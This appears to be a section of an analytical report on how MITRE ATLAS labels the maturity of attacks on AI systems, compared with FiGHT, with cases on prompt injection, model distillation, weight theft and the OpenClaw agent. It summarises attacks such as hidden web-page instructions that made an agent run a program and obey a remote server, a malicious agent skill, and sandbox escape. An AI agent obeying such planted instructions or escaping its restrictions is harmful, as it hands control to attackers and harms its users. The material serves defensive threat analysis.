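| Realized | "used by a threat actor in a real-world incident" that targeted an AI-enabled system |

Even the lowest level in ATLAS requires someone to have made the attack work, so an attack that has only been described does not qualify. FiGHT would list it as theoretical. ATLAS also separates tests on a researcher's own model from tests on a realistic system, while FiGHT labels both as proof of concept.

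It's hard to check how strictly MITRE applies the lowest level, "feasible". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, labels 14 of the 95 techniques and sub-techniques numbered up to AML.T0053 as feasible. Twelve of the 14 list no references. The entry on tampering with the supply of AI hardware is two sentences long and mentions no experiment. Some of the other entries hardly need an experiment, such as reading a company's conference papers to learn about its AI. MITRE keeps detailed accounts of attacks and tests separately, as case studies, so an entry with no references may still have supporting evidence.

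Of the same 95 entries, 45 (47%) are realized, meaning they have a recorded incident, 36 (38%) are demonstrated in a realistic test, and 14 (15%) are supported only by research. The 95 entries are mainly ATLAS's older techniques, and the proportions may differ among newer ones, which attackers have had less time to use.

A broad technique can have a higher level than the specific versions under it. MITRE's AI list rates prompt injection and its direct form as "realized", but in July 2026 it still rated the indirect form as only "demonstrated", meaning that it had no real incident. Less than three months later, MITRE added the indirect form to ATT&CK, its observation-based list. New evidence may have appeared in between, or the ATT&CK editors may have used their rule for unreported techniques.

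### What supports a realized entry

The entry on compromised AI software cites the attack on PyTorch in December 2022 and an Amazon security bulletin about its AI coding assistant. The PyTorch attack took files from real users, although its creator claimed to have meant no harm. Because the entry also cites the Amazon case, its label doesn't depend on whether that claim is true.

But the same entry also describes methods with weaker support. An attacker might notice a package name that AI coding tools often invent, publish a malicious package under that name, and wait for a programmer to install it. MITRE cites an article about this method, not an incident. A reader who saw only the word "realized" could easily think that attackers had used every method in the description.

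A clearer case supports the entry on AI agents' tools. Agents connect to other services through small programs, and MITRE cites a report that one such program, for the email service Postmark, was secretly stealing users' emails. The case fits the definition well because it had real victims and the attack directly involved an AI system.

A third entry covers services that resell access to AI models, which attackers can use to hide large distillation campaigns. MITRE relies partly on Anthropic's account of the campaigns against Claude, and outsiders can't check that account. The entry has the same label as one based on a malicious program anyone could have examined, because the levels describe what kind of event happened, not how trustworthy the report is.

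Some labels don't match the evidence. In April 2026, MITRE created an entry on phishing with deepfakes and marked it feasible, its level for techniques shown to work in research. Yet MITRE writes in the description that attackers have run "extensive" campaigns of this kind, and cites a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million. MITRE may have chosen the label because the top level, realized, requires attackers to target an AI system, and these fraudsters deceived people. If so, the definition can mislead readers, because anyone who looks only at realized techniques will miss one that attackers have already used.

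### What ATLAS has on stealing weights

Several ATLAS entries bear on the theft of a model. These are their levels in the July 2026 data:

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| AI Artifact Collection | Gathers models, datasets or records of a model's use | Realized |
| Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Copies AI files or other information out of a network | Realized |
| Extract AI Model | Trains another model on the victim's answers | Realized |
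| AI Intellectual Property Theft | Steals AI files, causing the owner economic harm | Realized |
| Full AI Model Access | Gains complete knowledge of a model, including its weights | Demonstrated |
| Hardware supply chain compromise | Tampers with the supply of AI chips or other devices | Feasible |

Exfiltration via Cyber Means covers any information that helps the attacker, so stolen training data or passwords could justify its label in the table. The table therefore doesn't show that criminals regularly steal model weights, although it may seem to at first. The entry is two sentences long and refers readers to ATT&CK for the methods. PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Exfiltration via Cyber Means*, links it to one mitigation.

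In one of MITRE's case studies, a Microsoft red team stole a complete model file during an exercise. The team signed in with a valid account, found the model and its training data, and copied both out of the network, according to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*. Because this was an exercise, the case on its own would support only the demonstrated level.

The name "Extract AI Model" is also misleading for readers of RAND's list, because MITRE's entry describes distillation, not recovery of the weights. Chinese companies' alleged distillation campaigns would therefore count as evidence for the entry.

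MITRE marks another entry for almost the same action, Train Proxy via Replication, as demonstrated. The attacker again copies a model by querying it, but wants the copy to practice further attacks on. The same campaign could therefore be labeled realized or only demonstrated depending on what its operators planned to do with the copy, which the victim may never find out.

Of these entries, Full AI Model Access is the closest to having the weights, and it has a more cautious level. Taken together, the labels fit the public record fairly well. Intruders have stolen various kinds of AI files, but there is no confirmed case of an intruder taking the complete weights of a leading model. A reader could learn this from ATLAS only by comparing several entries and knowing how MITRE uses the word "extract".

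### Monthly releases and rapid reports

In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) announced in May that users could filter the main ATLAS table by maturity and that MITRE had moved to monthly releases. These changes came from a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. The project also added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

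ATLAS has grown quickly as a result. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, not counting sub-techniques. LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives 84 for version 5.4.0, and the May release had 101 (MITRE, 2026). ATT&CK's Enterprise list, which was already much larger, gained only 11 techniques in the year to October 2026.

The shorter cycle seems to have reduced some delays. MITRE created the entry on resold AI access on 30 March 2026, five weeks after Anthropic described the distillation campaigns. ATT&CK's editors created the entry for Query Public AI Services two years after they retrieved the first report of it. However, this compares only one case from each list, and editors of a list that covers only AI have less to keep up with.

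For urgent subjects, MITRE now publishes rapid-response reports. MITRE (2026) released one on 9 February about OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without continuous supervision. It covered four cases, the latest of them only six days old:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, and was able to read passwords for connected services and take control of an agent's environment.
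- Researchers published a "skill", an add-on for the agent, that contained hidden malicious instructions. By exploiting flaws in the site that distributed it, they gave it more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's machine.
- The security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that made the agent run a program and then keep taking orders from a remote server.

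Researchers carried out all four attacks, so a list that requires observed use by real attackers might have waited to include them. But OpenClaw was spreading quickly, and its users could act on the warning immediately by closing the open control panels. MITRE identified seven new techniques and marked each in its table as demonstrated or realized.

Because MITRE worked quickly, it listed three techniques with no defence, only the note "Still Under Investigation". One of them is the technique in which an agent escapes from its restricted environment. CISA, by contrast, adds a flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities only when defenders have a clear action to take. MITRE's choice is reasonable for a new product, since a user who knows of an attack with no remedy can at least stop using the product.

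MITRE is less convincing when it recommends prioritizing the techniques that appear most often across the investigations and using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". All four cases came from researchers, so frequency mostly reflects what researchers chose to test. Maturity is also a poor substitute for likelihood, as the different histories of distillation and model extraction since 2024 show.

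### How entries move up, down or off

A label is useful only if someone updates it when the evidence changes. ATLAS labels a technique feasible after a laboratory result, demonstrated after a realistic test, and realized after an incident. Direct prompt injection may have moved from demonstrated to realized in 2026. The OpenClaw report's February table labelled all forms of prompt injection demonstrated, and by July the direct form was labelled realized. But the table may have used one label for the whole group, so the direct form's own label may not have changed.

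The July data can't settle this because it gives only the current level for each entry. It also gives the date each entry was last changed, but for most of the 95 entries that date is 27 May 2026, when MITRE evidently revised much of the file at once. Readers can't tell whether an editor reconsidered the evidence for a label last month or hasn't looked at it since September 2025. The deepfake phishing entry was also last changed on 27 May, but its label still doesn't match its description.

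MITRE defines its labels by what has happened at any time, so a technique labeled "realized" because of a 2023 attack keeps that label even if every vendor has since fixed the flaw. The label can therefore mean that attackers use the technique now or that they used it only in the past. An editor could lower it if the original report turned out to be false, but not because a decade had passed without new incidents.

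FiGHT has the same limitation when it comes to removing entries. Radle and colleagues do not require MITRE to remove a theoretical technique if nobody demonstrates it by a certain date. They allow MITRE to deprecate entries that are "no longer beneficial to track", a phrase Strom and colleagues also use for ATT&CK. They also mention merging techniques and removing unnecessary ones, but they do not mention failed predictions. A theoretical entry from 2022 could therefore stay in FiGHT indefinitely, even if every attempt to carry it out failed, unless an editor decided that it was unnecessary.

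These lists leave some trace of the entries they drop. MITRE normally releases FiGHT twice a year with a list of changes, keeps the earlier versions, and retains deprecated entries in the data. It also marks deprecated techniques in the ESTM data so that users can filter them out. In the July ATLAS data, 13 of the 54 main technique numbers from T0000 to T0053 have no entry. A missing number doesn't show whether MITRE merged the technique into another, withdrew it or never used the number.

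### What happens to the labels in use

There is little evidence on whether labels change defenders' plans. Nobody appears to have compared the decisions of teams that saw the labels with those of teams that did not. The way others republish ATLAS gives a partial answer.

PromptRiskDB keeps the maturity level and adds its own priority score next to it (138 for Exfiltration via Cyber Means). A busy reader might well use the score and ignore the level. LatticeFlow, which sells AI testing, gives the total number of techniques without breaking it down by level. D3FEND, MITRE's own catalogue of defences, repeats MITRE's definition of the technique *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* but omits its level. That technique is rated "realized" because of distillation, while two other attacks under the same heading, both aimed at private training data, are rated only "feasible".

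Labels thus tend to get lost when entries move from one tool to another. Many ATLAS users may not have noticed the labels in the first months, because MITRE initially put them in the data file and did not announce the filter on the website until 2026.

Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to set priorities between emerging and mature threats, but a team with little time will be tempted to select "realized" and ignore the rest. It would then miss indirect prompt injection and deepfake phishing, along with any attack that has happened but has not reached MITRE.

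### One theft route under two sets of labels

TEE.fail, the attack by Chuang and colleagues on protected hardware, can serve as a test of the labels. Suppose a dishonest cloud operator uses it to forge the proof that a machine is protected, then copies the weights an AI company sends to it.

FiGHT covers only 5G, but its labels could apply to any attack. The table shows how an editor might label this route as the evidence grew.

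| State of the evidence | FiGHT's label | ATLAS's level |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer sees from the chip's design that the encryption repeats itself | Theoretical | Not admitted |
| Researchers forge the proof on their own server | Proof of concept | Feasible or demonstrated |
| A red team uses the forgery to obtain a company's real weights | Proof of concept | Demonstrated |
| A criminal steals a company's weights this way | Observed | Realized |

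The published work has reached the second row. It is easy to label under FiGHT's scheme, but its ATLAS label depends on what counts as a realistic AI-enabled system. Chuang and colleagues ran AI software on hardware that anyone can buy and passed Nvidia's real check, which is a good argument for "demonstrated". But no company sent them its weights, and a real company might have noticed something wrong or refused to use that provider. The most accurate labels would be "demonstrated" for the forgery and "feasible" for the theft of weights.

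FiGHT's labels would have allowed an earlier warning, because an editor could have listed the route as soon as the engineer described it. An early warning matters here because Intel can't repair the flaw in existing processors. ATLAS's levels would be more informative later, because the FiGHT label would stay the same even after a successful red-team theft, which would be important news for anyone renting such machines.

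Neither set of labels works well for attacks with several steps. Intruders have tampered with equipment and stolen signing keys for years, so an editor who labelled those steps separately could mark both as observed, even though the route that combines them has no recorded victim. An editor should label the route by whether anyone has carried it out from start to finish, and can list the better-supported steps beneath it.

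### Whether one label can serve both detection and design

A detection team can reasonably start with entries labelled as used in real attacks, provided that those entries also describe what the attacker did. A team choosing hardware or planning a building also needs to know things such as how much an attack would cost the company and how long the defence would take to install.

The ATLAS entry on hardware supply chains has the maturity level "feasible", so it would come last in a list sorted by maturity. A monitoring team could accept that order, since it may be unable to detect a chip altered before delivery. But a team about to order thousands of chips would be wrong to rank the entry last, because it can check the supplier now and can't easily replace the chips later. RAND, which accepted evidence from attacks on other kinds of target, found documented use of all three of its supply-chain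 vectors.

Among MITRE's lists for embedded systems, EMB3D starts from a device's properties and suggests what the manufacturer should build in. ESTM describes the attacker's steps and, according to Zuniga and colleagues, does not yet give specific advice on defences. A designer can therefore use EMB3D to start from the threats to a particular component, whatever the evidence for them, while an analyst can use ESTM to start from an attacker's behaviour.

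RAND also separates feasibility from evidence by scoring how feasible each attack vector is for five classes of attacker. A company worried only about amateurs can set aside an attack that requires a state's resources, even if it is well documented. ATLAS's maturity level can't support that decision, because it records that someone carried out an attack but not how much skill or money it took.
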